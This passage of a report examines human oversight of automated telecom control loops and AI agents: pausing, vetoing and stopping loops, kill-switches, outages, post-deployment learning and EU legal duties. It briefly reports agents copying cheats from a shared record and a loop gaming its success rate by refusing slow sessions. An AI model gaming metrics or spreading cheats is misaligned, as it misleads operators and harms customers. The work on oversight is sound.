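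The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of growth, so the operator would need a larger reserve near railway stations. Keeping every cell switched on is a safe fallback because it preserves coverage, though it wastes energy. Some other tasks have no obviously safe fallback. For example, an overloaded core network may have to refuse some phones whichever controller is running it.

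## How people can override the network

Automatic checks cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, so operators also need ways for people to step in. The NGMN Alliance distinguishes between a human in the loop, who performs a step in the control loop such as approving its actions, and a human on the loop, who acts only in exceptional circumstances. Today's networks keep people in the loop, at least for approvals, but at level 4 operators will rely much more on people on the loop.

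### Six kinds of override

Suppose a loop is putting cells to sleep across a city to save energy, and an engineer thinks it is going too far. The engineer could intervene in six ways:

| Override | What the engineer does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Permits each plan before the loop carries it out | Nothing, until the engineer answers |
| Veto | Blocks or reverses one action | The loop, which can take other actions |
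| Pause | Halts the loop at a set point | Other loops |
| Withdrawing the intent | Deletes the energy target | Other intents, and perhaps the changes already made |
| Switching off the model | Disables the model that chooses the cells | The rest of the loop, possibly with nothing to guide it |
| Manual control | Sets the cells by hand | Any loop that can still change the same cells |

### Approval, veto and pause

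ETSI's closed-loop specification GS ZSM 009-1 (ETSI, 2021) defines a way to pause a loop (clause 9.2.4). The loop's designers typically choose the "pause points" in advance, for example after the analysis stage. An engineer, or a program with the same rights, switches on the ones they want. When the loop reaches an active pause point, it halts and notifies whoever switched that point on. With a pause point after the decision stage, an engineer could read the loop's plan, then either edit it and let the loop continue or stop the loop.

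The engineer can also set a time limit and choose whether the loop stops or continues if nobody answers. An operator can use this setting to move people from in the loop, where the loop stops unless they approve each plan, to on the loop, where it continues unless they veto a plan in time.

Version 1.1.1 leaves several gaps. Its general requirement for control of a running loop is only a recommendation ("should", clause 5.2). Support for pausing on demand is optional. A pause takes effect only at the loop's next pause point, so a loop that has passed its last one will act before it pauses. Each pause halts only one flow of work through the loop, and others may be running at the same time. A management domain does not have to offer the pause service outside the domain, so a central operations team may be unable to pause a loop inside a supplier's radio system. The specification does not cover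 loops that run entirely inside a piece of equipment.

Clauses 4 to 7.6 of 3GPP's TS 28.567 V19.0.0, published as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), contain no pause points. The nearest equivalent to approval is an optional mode in which a loop only recommends actions. To veto decisions, an operator can set conditions in advance, such as a minimum confidence, and have the loop report any decision they block (clause 5.1.2.5).

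An engineer "should" be able to make the loop undo an action, and may also bar it from changing a particular network function again (clauses 5.2.2.2 and 5.2.3). But the loop does not wait for feedback, so if it acts every minute and an engineer needs five minutes to read its report, it will have acted about five more times before the request to undo arrives.

### Stopping the loop, the goal or the model

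The standards contain more provisions for stopping a loop than for any other override. GS ZSM 009-1 requires every loop with an operation phase to support "deactivation", which stops the loop from running (clause 8.1.3.4). "Termination" removes the loop from the system and is irreversible (clause 8.1.3.5). Deactivation is the safer choice in an emergency, because staff who terminate a loop by mistake have to create and register it again.

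3GPP similarly lets an engineer lock or delete a loop. But the software that coordinates loops can unlock them, so it could restart a loop that an engineer had stopped. To prevent this, the operator would have to deny the software permission to unlock anything that a person has locked.

An engineer might prefer to redirect a loop while it is running. ETSI allows changes to the values in a loop's goal, or a switch to another goal from a list fixed at the design stage (clause 8.1.4.3), so a loop designed only to save energy could not be switched to restoring coverage. ETSI also mentions disabling particular actions (clause 8.2.5.5.2), which would let an engineer forbid sleep mode while the loop continued to adjust power. ETSI leaves most of the capabilities needed for this kind of coordination to future work.

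3GPP's intent specification, TS 28.312, lets the operator modify or delete an intent, the goal behind a control loop's actions. Deleting an intent does not necessarily reverse changes already made. For example, deleting a target of 20% less energy does not in itself wake the cells that are asleep, and the system may keep them asleep to meet another intent.

The least selective control is the activation status of a machine-learning function in TS 28.105, which Sharma criticises as all or nothing. To stop the energy-saving rApp from switching off cell 12, the only cell with emergency service in its area, staff would have to disable the rApp's model for all the other cells too. Engineers may hesitate to use a control with such a wide effect, especially if they are unsure that anything is wrong.

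### Manual control

When an engineer changes a setting by hand, the control loops must not change it back. In the earlier example, the energy loop and the throughput loop kept reversing each other's power setting. If an engineer sets the power to 40 watts, the energy loop could return it to 20 the next time it runs. A note in 3GPP's TS 28.100 gives human decisions the highest authority, but a loop can follow this rule only if it can detect that a person made the decision.

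TS 28.567 partly supports human override. A control loop should be able to retrieve a parameter's earlier values and who last changed it (clauses 5.4.2.7 and 5.4.3). The examples of who might have changed it are all software, such as other loops and machine-learning functions. The loop needs only to take this history into account. Clauses 4 to 7.6 of V19.0.0 contain no procedure for a person to reserve a parameter and later release it.

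3GPP's older specifications for service-assurance loops include a "disallowed list" that limits a loop's execution, according to slides that 3GPP (2025) prepared for a workshop with ETSI's zero-touch group. The loop in clause 6.3.1.2 of TS 28.567 has no such list among its own fields. An operator can get a similar effect by removing a cell from the loop's control scope, if access permissions enforce that scope.

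### Kill-switches and what they leave behind

In August 2026, NGMN Alliance set out what operators want from a kill-switch (section 4.4 of its paper). Engineers can activate it by hand, or it can activate automatically when something crosses a red line, with examples covering KPIs, security breaches and runaway behaviour by an agent. The system has to stop in a controlled order that keeps the live network safe, and it "must not crash instantly". It also has to preserve its logs, which investigators would need to reconstruct what the agent did.

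The paper is not binding, and it leaves the details of the shutdown open. Suppose the city's energy loop has put 200 cells to sleep by 3 a.m. and would normally wake them at 6. A shutdown could work like this:

1. The management system refuses new actions from the loop.
2. It completes or cancels any half-finished change.
3. It wakes the cells in batches and checks each batch before starting the next.
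4. It notifies the engineers and the other loops that the energy loop no longer controls the cells.
5. It saves the logs where the loop cannot alter them.

If staff locked the loop, the cells could still be asleep when commuters arrived, because the loop that wakes them would have stopped. Other loops need to be handled differently. When staff stop one that tunes handovers, for example, keeping the present settings may be safer than restoring last month's, which might no longer suit the network.

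TS 28.567 has no equivalent of this sequence. It allows a loop two administrative states, locked and unlocked (clause 6.4.1). ITU-T Recommendation X.731, which 3GPP cites for the meaning of these states, also defines a third, "shutting down", in which a resource finishes serving its current users but accepts no new ones. Adding that state would be a modest first step. An operator can ask for a backup of the affected object before a fault-repair loop starts work, but support for this is optional (clause 6.3.7.2).

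TS 28.567 recommends that operators be able to define conditions that delete a loop (clause 5.1.3). This comes close to an automatic kill-switch, but the data model for triggers has fields only for creating a loop and assembling one from components (clause 6.3.4.2). Deleting a loop would also not wake the cells.

An automatic trigger needs a measure that the loop cannot improve without improving the service. A kill-switch that monitored only the reported success rate would not have stopped the loop that refused slow sessions, but a limit on refusals would have. The limit also has to allow for normal variation, because a switch that stops the loop every few days will tempt staff to disable it.

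NGMN concludes that current standards do not seem to cover kill-switches fully (Appendix B), though it describes such gaps as perceived and says its review is not exhaustive or definitive. The two closed-loop specifications support its conclusion. Both let a consumer stop a loop, but neither the description of deactivation in GS ZSM 009-1 V1.1.1 (clause 8.1.3.4) nor clauses 4 to 7.6 of TS 28.567 V19.0.0 include steps for leaving the live network in a safe state.

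### What reaches the engineer

NGMN also found that existing frameworks do not adequately cover how engineers receive escalations and how they validate, override or tune an agent's decisions at runtime. Operators may therefore develop their own solutions, leading to inconsistent safety practices. Many of the necessary interfaces, mostly dashboards, "do not exist today" (section 4.1).

ETSI defines escalation as informing another entity that a loop cannot achieve its goal with the means under its control. The message can include the loop's earlier attempts to solve the problem, which would help an engineer responding to it. But the definition allows escalation "with or without acknowledgment" (clause 3.1 of GS ZSM 009-1), so a loop could send the message to an unattended screen without detecting that nobody has read it.

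In TS 28.567, the recipient of an escalation, usually other software, first decides whether it can take the case. Clause 7.4 specifies what happens if the recipient accepts the request, but not if it declines or ignores it. An operator could add a simple rule that sends unanswered escalations to a named person after a few minutes and prevents the loop from taking further action on the matter in the meantime.

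NGMN reports that TM Forum is specifying new roles and processes for staff. It also reports that the IETF approved a session on agent communication in June 2026, which could lead to a working group covering human-in-the-loop interactions. NGMN asks operators to define their own requirements for how people and agents interact. Regulation may add pressure, since Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

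### Whether people can keep up

Some loops run too fast for people to intervene in time, even with a good interface. If an engineer takes two minutes to notice a problem and lock a loop, a loop with a one-second cycle will have run 120 times, and one with a ten-millisecond cycle 12,000 times. People can override such loops only by setting limits beforehand or stopping them after some damage has occurred.

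Slower loops create a different problem when many need human review at once. Suppose a cable fault causes 300 loops to reach their pause points within a few minutes. Six engineers are on duty, each needs two minutes per case, and the time limit is ten minutes, so they can review only 30 cases in time. The other 270 loops will act without review if the default is to continue, or be out of action during the outage if the default is to stop.

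Neither default suits every loop. An operator could let loops continue if their actions are easy to reverse and stop loops that could cut off emergency calls. The operator could also group cases with the same cause, so that one decision about the cable settles most of the 300 cases.

People also lose skills that they rarely use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the easier parts of a job and leaves people with the hardest parts, while giving them less practice. Suppose 20 engineers repair 400 faults a month, or 20 each. If software takes over 98% of the faults, eight remain, probably the ones it could not solve, and each engineer handles one about every two and a half months.

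Drills can preserve some of this skill. An operator could have staff run part of the network by hand for a few hours each month, or practise on a digital twin. NGMN also proposes AI "co-pilots" to help engineers with the remaining manual work. These could speed up repairs, but a co-pilot that relies on the same model or data as the failed agent may repeat the agent's mistake.

### When staff lost the means to intervene

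Two major outages show how an operator can lose manual control altogether. An AI agent did not cause either of them.

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and internet services for around a day, affecting more than 12 million customers. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024), written by the consultancy Xona Partners for Canada's telecom regulator, found that staff had removed a filter during an upgrade. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers. Without it, the extra information overloaded the routers and the core network failed.

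Staff managed this equipment through a network that depended on the same core, so they lost access too. They also relied on Rogers' own services to talk to one another, so the company had to send SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers has since separated its management network from the core, and Canada's large operators have agreed to help one another in emergencies, including by serving one another's customers.

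Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 lasted about six hours. In *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote that a command issued during routine maintenance to check the capacity of the network linking Facebook's data centres had disconnected them all. A bug stopped a tool from blocking the command. The servers that direct users to Facebook's addresses then automatically withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do if they could not reach the data centres.

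The engineers could not use their normal connection or the separate emergency one, and many of their internal tools had also stopped working. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. They then restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic and electricity demand could have caused further failures. Janardhan said earlier drills had helped with this, but Facebook had never practised losing the whole network between its data centres. He promised stronger testing and drills, and said the company would look for ways to simulate such an event.

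A kill-switch could fail in the same way if engineers can reach it only through the network that the agent has just broken. The operator needs a separate route to the controls and has to test it with the main network off, since Facebook's emergency route failed when staff needed it. Automatic triggers can also be risky. The servers' automatic withdrawal was sensible for one faulty server but harmful when every server withdrew at once. Similarly, if all of an operator's agents share one trigger, a single bad measurement could stop them all.

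### When intervention does harm

Operators can argue that people still supervise the agents running their networks. None of the 50 operators that TeckNexus tracks has removed human review of exceptions, and NGMN expects early deployments to prioritise bounded uses where operators can maintain sufficient human oversight. This is good evidence that people remain involved, but it does not show how often they catch a bad decision or whether they could still take over if their tools failed.

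More human intervention does not always make a network safer. Both outages began with a change that people made. At Rogers, a risk-assessment algorithm had also lowered the upgrade's rating from high to low after its earlier phases went well, so the change that caused the outage received too little scrutiny. Human review can also prolong an outage, and NGMN lists waiting for approval of major decisions among the causes of slow fault repair.

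An operator should check manual commands as well as automatic ones. A rule against switching off the last cell that provides emergency service should apply to engineers as well as rApps. Staff may need to bypass a faulty check in an emergency, but the operator could require a second person's consent and record the bypass. NGMN's framework includes a log of human actions alongside the ag
 logs.

Letting engineers veto an agent's decisions is worthwhile only if the harm they prevent outweighs the harm of blocking good decisions. Suppose 1% of an agent's 10,000 decisions are harmful, and engineers who review them all stop 90% of the harmful ones but also block 5% of the good ones. They stop 90 harmful actions and block 495 good ones. Before counting the engineers' time, the review does more good than harm only if the average harmful action it stops would have done more than 5.5 times as much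 damage as the average needless veto. Switching off a cell that people need for emergency calls easily exceeds that threshold, but a slightly wasteful power setting probably does not.

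## Learning after deployment

An engineer who has watched a model for months knows roughly when to trust it and when to step in. That experience goes out of date if the model keeps learning. A network system can learn after deployment in three main ways:

| Form of learning | What changes | When someone can test the change |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The model's parameters, at intervals | Before the new version goes live |
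| Online learning | The model's parameters, while it controls the live network | Only on a snapshot, because the model keeps changing |
| Memory | An agent's stored notes, while its language model stays fixed | Before the agent uses or shares a note, if anyone treats the note as a change |

### How learning goes wrong

In the earlier motorway example, a model learns during roadworks that a cell is empty at night and keeps putting it to sleep after the road reopens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cell normally has 60 users at 1 a.m., the roadworks close the road for 60 nights, and the model puts the cell to sleep if its average over the last 90 nights is below 25 users. When the road reopens, the last 90 nights include 60 with no users and 30 normal ones, so the average is 20 and the cell goes to sleep. Even with accurate counts, the average would not rise above 25 until 38 nights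 later.

A cell put to sleep to save energy serves nobody, so it records zero users. After 30 nights asleep, its average is also zero. The model's predictions then match its data perfectly, so an alarm for poor accuracy would never go off. An operator can break this feedback by keeping the cell awake on a few random nights, or by using data that the model cannot influence, such as counts from road sensors. Waking the cell one night in ten would reduce the energy saving by a tenth.

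Retraining can also make a model forget. Suppose engineers test an old and a new version of a fault-repair model on 10,000 ordinary faults and 20 faults from severe storms:

| Version | Ordinary faults solved | Storm faults solved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9,500 | 18 | 95.0% |
| New | 9,700 | 4 | 96.8% |

The new version looks better overall, although it has lost most of its ability to handle storm faults. A separate pass mark for storm faults would reveal this.

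Online learning has the same problems and gives operators less time to notice them. A system that learns by trial and error also has to try actions with unknown results, and in a live network the errors affect customers. If a control loop makes 10,000 decisions a day and experiments in 1% of them, it runs 100 experiments a day on customers' phone service.

An agent with a fixed model can still change its behaviour, because its decisions also depend on the notes it retrieves. Suppose an agent restarts a radio unit during a thunderstorm and the alarm clears. It records that a restart fixes this alarm, but the alarm may have cleared because the storm passed. If 40 agents read the note, they will all restart radio units in the next storm, and every storm that passes will seem to confirm the lesson. A check of software versions would not detect this change, because the model stays the same. Agents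 in Vaid's experiments copied cheats from a shared record, which shows that bad lessons can spread this way too.

Under TS 28.105, 3GPP's specification for managing machine-learning models, conventional models can also share "ML knowledge" with one another, for example as a table of recommended outputs (clause 6.2b.2.10). This lets suppliers share what a model has learned without handing over the model itself. The example in ETSI's edition, V19.3.0, is a model that manages phones' movement between cells by day and helps to train one for the night. A flaw in the daytime model could carry over to the night-time model. A training request that uses ML knowledge cannot also supply collected data (clause 7.3a.1.2.2.1), so an operator should test the new model on night-time measurements before using it.

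### An experiment with four years of network data

*LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2023) studied models that forecast KPIs, using more than four years of data from a large US mobile operator. It found drift in many important KPIs, whatever the type of model or the amount of training data. Frequent retraining on new data did not solve the problem and could make the forecasts less accurate.

The study's method identifies the inputs and periods that contribute most to the errors, then drops some old examples from the training data and repeats others that matter more. This gave better forecasts, with fewer rounds of retraining, than retraining on a schedule or whenever drift appeared. The study suggests that an operator should find out why a model has become worse before retraining it. It tested forecasts rather than automatic control, so it does not measure the damage from a model that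 learns from the effects of its own actions.

### The life cycle of a model in TS 28.105

TS 28.105 binds suppliers that claim conformance. Clause 4a.0 of V19.3.0 divides a model's life into five steps (3GPP has since issued V19.5.0):

| Step | What happens | After a poor result | Can the supplier skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Software fits the model to data and may validate it on a held-back part of the same data set | Train again | No |
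| Testing | The model runs on separate data | Retrain | Not marked as optional |
| Emulation | The model runs in an imitation of the network | Retrain | Yes |
| Deployment | Software loads the model where the network will use it | Not specified in this clause | Yes, for example if the model trains where it runs |
| Inference | The model produces outputs for the live network | Retrain or update | No |

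Emulation can reveal that a model performs poorly or harms other functions. 3GPP's slides on the life cycle state that retraining is "required" in either case, but a supplier that skips emulation will not get that warning.

An operator or another program can request retraining. The supplier's training software can also start it by itself when performance falls, feedback arrives or new data become available (clauses 6.2b.2.1 and 6.2b.2.2). The software "shall" let the operator set the performance thresholds that trigger retraining (clause 6.2b.3). But an accuracy threshold would help the motorway cell only if the measurements came from outside the model's control.

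The operator can also compare the model's training conditions with its current ones. The data model requires a field for the expected conditions but makes the field for the actual conditions optional (clause 7.2a.2.1.2). An operator would benefit from requiring the optional field in its purchase contract, since it could then see, for example, that a model trained beside a closed road now works beside an open one.

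The supplier "shall" be able to test a model on request and to start tests itself (clause 6.2c.3), but clauses 4a to 7.3a.4.2.3 of V19.3.0 do not require it to test every retrained version. The performance indicators that the specification lists for testing, such as precision and average error, measure how well the model predicts, not how it affects coverage or emergency calls, though suppliers may add other indicators. The software that trained the model may also test it (clause 6.2c.2.1).

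An operator requesting an update can set a minimum improvement, and the system "shall not" apply an update that falls short (clause 7.3a.4.2.2.1). This helps prevent pointless changes, but the forgetful fault-repair model would still pass if the minimum were one percentage point. Changing one model can also affect others that work with it, so the specification lets an operator request a test of the whole group.

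A new version of the model can be approved in two ways. An authorised engineer or program can request that the system load it, or the supplier's software can load it by itself under a policy that the operator has set. The software may do so only when all the policy's conditions are met (clause 7.3a.3.2.2.1). For example, a policy could require 95% accuracy in tests and allow loading only between 2 and 4 a.m.

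Neither route requires a person to approve each version. If the model trains where it runs, the supplier may also skip the loading step, in which case the policy has nothing to control. An operator that wants human approval should require it in the contract, including for models that train in place.

### Online learning in the standard

Clause 6.2b.2.16 of TS 28.105 describes reinforcement learning in two modes. In offline mode, the model learns from data the network collected earlier, and engineers can test it before deployment. In online mode, the model learns and acts on the live network at the same time. Testing and emulation might not be separate steps in this mode, and a new version of the model may go into use automatically.

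A note states that V19.3.0 does not support online mode. This limit is sensible, but other clauses make it less clear. Clause 6.2b.3 recommends that suppliers report whether they offer online or offline learning. Clause 6.2b.2.16.2.2 lets an operator choose to train in the live network, and clause 6.5.2.2.1 mentions functions that learn new characteristics while in use. A supplier could reasonably read these clauses as preparation for a later release or as permission to implement online learning in its own way.

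The specification recognises that trial and error can be unsafe. It recommends that operators be able to set the range of configurations a learner may explore, the parts of the network it may affect and the performance it must maintain. It also describes three fallbacks if the learner behaves unexpectedly: switch to a method without reinforcement learning, return to the previous step, or stop learning. But the eight requirements for reinforcement learning in clause 6.2b.3 all use "should", and none covers these fallbacks.

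### Architectures designed to keep changing

The architecture in ITU-T Recommendation Y.3061 makes change a normal function of the network. Evolution produces new versions of the network's controllers, experimentation tries them out, and adaptation brings suitable controllers into use as conditions change. Evolution can change how a controller is put together, so an earlier test may have been run on quite a different design. Retraining under TS 28.105 is more limited, because the new version has to keep the same types of input and output.

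Y.3061 has the advantage of treating experiments as a separate function, but their value depends largely on what they include. If software creates 500 controllers and tests them all on ordinary weekdays, it may select one that fails on New Year's Eve. Operators therefore need to add rare events to the experiments and keep some of those events out of the selection process.

ETSI's study GR ZSM 021 makes "adaptive learning" one of its four principles for autonomous agents, meaning that they continuously improve their behaviour through feedback (clause 6.2). In its fault-repair scenario, agents learn from the outcomes of their own repairs (clause 5.1). Their long-term memory is also meant to outlast them (clause 6.3.1). This preserves useful experience, but retiring a faulty agent does not by itself remove the mistaken lessons it learned.

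The study recommends tracing the basis of decisions, which could help an engineer find the note that led to a bad restart. Clauses 4 to 8 of V1.1.1, which are informative, include neither a retest after an agent learns nor a way to withdraw a wrong lesson from other agents.

### When a certified agent changes

The NGMN Alliance warns that an AI agent may no longer pass its certification after adapting. This warning applies to every agent that fits NGMN's definition, which includes the ability to learn and adapt over time. In section 4.4 of its 2026 paper, NGMN writes that "any learning must itself be monitored and controlled". Self-modification in production is still under debate because it complicates verification and control. The industry has not settled how to certify agents, though some have proposed a kind of driver's licence for them.

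NGMN also found that most standards bodies have been "mostly silent" on testing agents before they join the network and handling drift afterwards, though TM Forum's AI Native Blueprint project is a partial exception (Appendix B). The gap is smaller for conventional models, because TS 28.105 provides at least the tools for testing and version control. The specification's definition of retraining concerns a new version of a trained model (clause 3.1), so it does not cover an agent's notes.

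NGMN's proposal that an agent keep the same identity throughout its life could make the problem worse. A lasting identity keeps the agent's record and reputation attached to it, which helps investigators, but the agent could also keep the trust it has earned after new learning changes how it behaves. The proposed reputation scores can gradually give less weight to old evidence, but this does not help much when an agent changes suddenly. An operator could keep the identity and start a new record whenever the agent's model or memory changes substantially.

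The same applies to an autonomy level validated on a particular date. Suppose an assessor gives a fault-repair system a level of 4.0 in June, and the system then retrains every month. By December, it has retrained six times. The level may still be correct, because it measures whether people or software do the work, and software still does all of it. But any evidence from June about how well the system performs is out of date.

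Frequent updates also make it hard to collect new evidence. The earlier agent, which makes 200 changes a day, needed 15 days without an outage to show that its failure rate was probably below one in 1,000. If it updates weekly, each version makes 1,400 changes, which can rule out only failure rates above about one in 470. The operator could combine the records of several versions, but only if it has good reason to think they behave alike.

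Small risks add up as well. If each monthly retraining has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault that tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is:

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%

A more useful certificate would name the model version, the state of the agent's memory and the test conditions, so that operators could tell when the certificate no longer applies. ITU's proposed trust grades, which last only until the next evaluation, would also suit a learning system better if every major update triggered an evaluation.

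### What the remedies cost

Freezing the model is the simplest way to keep a certificate valid. For an agent, the operator also has to freeze its memory and stop the supplier from replacing the language model behind it. But a frozen model gradually becomes less suited to its job as the network changes, for example when new buildings block signals or people move. Freezing may still be the right choice for software that controls the core network, where a harmful change in learned behavior could affect millions of people.

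Certifying every new version of a model allows learning but takes a lot of work. If an operator has 50 models, retrains each one monthly and spends two working days on each certification, this takes 100 working days a month, or about five full-time engineers. Automatic tests can reduce the work, but somebody has to keep adding cases for new conditions, such as a motorway reopening after roadworks.

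An agent's memory changes too often to certify each note separately. An agent that writes 30 notes a day would need 30 certifications a day. The operator could instead hold new notes in a separate store, test the agent with a week's notes at once, and then release those notes to other agents. The other agents would receive the notes up to a week later, which is usually acceptable for antenna settings but could be a serious drawback during a new kind of outage.

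A third option is to approve a range of change in advance. An operator could let a model learn any antenna tilt between two and eight degrees without a new certificate. TS 28.105 supports this by letting operators configure the allowed ranges of a model's outputs (clause 6.1). However, the model cannot then adopt a better setting that lies outside the range. Ranges also work poorly for decisions with only two options, such as whether a cell sleeps. For these, the operator needs a rule, such as one that keeps a cell covering a motorway awake whatever the model has learned.

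Continuous monitoring can catch changes that no test anticipated. TS 28.105 is relatively strong on monitoring, since suppliers "shall" be able to provide evaluations of a model's outputs and related performance data (clause 6.5.1.3). But monitoring finds a problem only after it has affected someone, and it is slowest where there are few users. Suppose a new version raises the share of dropped calls from 1% to 2%. Detecting this reliably takes roughly 1,000 calls, which a busy city cell may carry in a few hours. A village cell with 50 calls a day would need about three weeks.

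For most tasks, the best arrangement is probably to let some models keep learning after deployment and keep others fixed. An energy-saving model in a city with many overlapping cells can learn within an approved range under close monitoring, because a mistake there is usually small and easy to reverse. For a cell that provides the only emergency coverage in its area, the operator should use a fixed version of the model until a new one has passed its tests.

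Whichever arrangement it chooses, the operator needs a way to recover if learning makes the system worse. TS 28.105 describes replacing a poor model with an earlier one that worked better, or running the network without machine learning (clause 6.5.6.2.1). It recommends, but does not require, that suppliers register each model with the information needed to load it again (clause 6.4.1.3). For an agent, the operator also has to save the earlier memory, because restoring the old model with the newer memory could cause the same mistake again.

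## Legal duties and lessons for other critical infrastructure

Most safeguards in telecom standards are optional, so an operator's binding obligations come mainly from the law. The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, most of the AI that runs telecom networks is not high-risk, though people often claim that it is, and Sharma calls it "likely high-risk".

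### When network AI counts as high-risk

Under point 2 of Annex III of the Act, AI is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, traffic on the roads, or a utility that provides power, heat, gas or water. Public telecom networks can be critical digital infrastructure, so whether the AI that runs them is high-risk depends mainly on what counts as a safety component.

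The EU amended the definition in July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The supplier determines the intended purpose. Recital 7 of the amendment excludes from the first route systems that serve only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate work. An energy-saving rApp therefore has no safety function. It could still qualify by the second route, because a malfunction that switches off the only cell with emergency coverage could stop someone from calling an ambulance.

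The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower. They classify an AI system as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against physical harm or damage, and only if an EU country has designated the operator as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same product could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another. An operator does not have to tell suppliers about its designation, but it can use the purchase contract to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

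The first four systems in this table are the Commission's examples. The last two are cases from earlier sections, and their entries are based on the Commission's reasoning and on the assumption that the operator is a critical entity.

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and the building |
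| Network optimisation or load prediction | No | It improves service but has no direct safety function |
| Management of trouble tickets | No | It supports staff |
| Detection of unauthorised access | No | Its purpose is purely cybersecurity |
| rApp that puts cells to sleep | Probably not | Its purpose is to save energy |
| AI validator that stops the rApp from switching off the last emergency cell | Unclear | It protects people, but not the network's physical integrity |

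The validator fits the Act's definition better than the rApp does, because its whole purpose is to reduce a risk to people. An operator could thus take on legal duties by adding an AI safeguard to an agent that had none. Using a fixed rule instead would avoid this, since the Act does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people.

The Commission's examples are not entirely consistent. Its draft classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances, but a control loop that blocks emergency calls could also delay an ambulance. The Commission could distinguish the two cases on the grounds that faulty traffic lights also cause collisions, whereas a faulty cell causes no physical damage. However, that distinction comes from the draft's focus on physical integrity, and the Act's definition also protects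 people's health and safety.

The Commission published the draft, which is not law, in May 2026, before the amended definition took effect. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Operators should therefore keep a written explanation of how they classified each system.

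AI built into a product can also be high-risk under a separate rule, which applies only if the AI is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body to assess its conformity. The Commission mentions radio equipment as a regulated product, and this could include a base station.

### The duties and their dates

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready:

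| Date | Systems that have to comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as radio equipment |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems used by public authorities |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2028 without meeting the duties.

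This exemption is hard to apply to systems that learn or gain new tools. Recital 39 explains the exemption but does not mention retraining, so a supplier could argue that new parameters leave the design unchanged. Giving a repair agent control of the transport network looks more like a significant change. The exemption could also discourage safety improvements, because a major redesign would bring the system under the full rules.

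Four articles of the Act are especially relevant to autonomous networks. Telecom standards provide some of the evidence that a supplier would need:

| Article | Main duty for high-risk AI | Useful telecom provision | What the supplier still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them and test against thresholds set in advance | Tests and performance thresholds in TS 28.105 | That the tests cover harm to people as well as prediction errors |
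| 12, logging | Record relevant events automatically | Action logs in GS ZSM 009-1 | That the logs reveal risky situations and major changes |
| 14, human oversight | Let people interpret outputs, override them and stop the system safely | Pausing and deactivation in GS ZSM 009-1 | That stopping the loop leaves the network in a safe state |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and withstand errors, faults and attacks | Fallbacks in TS 28.105 | That the fallbacks work in the live network |

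Sharma argues that no telecom standard provides the controls in Article 14(4). This is slightly overstated, because both closed-loop specifications let people stop a loop, but they do not specify a safe state for the network after the stop.

Article 15 also requires suppliers of systems that continue to learn to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions, as with the sleeping motorway cell. Under Article 43, changes a system makes as it learns do not require a new conformity assessment if the supplier specified and documented them in the original one. An approved range of antenna tilts could fit this rule, but an agent that invents new kinds of action would be hard to describe beforehand.

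Most of these duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. An operator that buys the system is a "deployer" and must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator that builds its own agent has both sets of duties.

Conformance with a telecom standard is useful evidence, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, that presumption requires a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. TS 28.105, TS 28.567 and GS ZSM 009-1 do not have this status under the Act. A supplier can include logs and test reports produced under these standards in its file, but it must still explain how they satisfy each article.

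### Network duties that apply anyway

Operators have other legal duties whether or not their AI is high-risk. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers public telecom network providers of every size. It requires them to manage risks to their networks with measures that include incident handling, backups, crisis management and checks on suppliers.

NIS2 is not limited to attacks, because its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of a service. If an energy-saving loop mistakenly disconnects a city, the operator may therefore have to report it. For a significant incident, the deadlines are:

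- 24 hours after becoming aware of it for an early warning
- 72 hours after becoming aware of it for a fuller notification
- one month after that notification for a final report, including the likely root cause

EU countries apply these rules through their own laws, so the details differ by country. The rules may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU was still negotiating amendments to NIS2 in summer 2026.

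Article 108 of the European Electronic Communications Code also requires countries to ensure that providers of voice services take all necessary measures for uninterrupted access to emergency services. This duty matters for cell 12, and an operator cannot avoid it by classifying the rApp as an optimisation tool.

These laws protect the service as a whole but give little guidance on the AI. An operator could comply by keeping a fixed rule against switching off the last emergency cell, without testing the rApp's model. The AI Act would require more detailed evidence about the model, but only if it were high-risk.

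### How ready operators are

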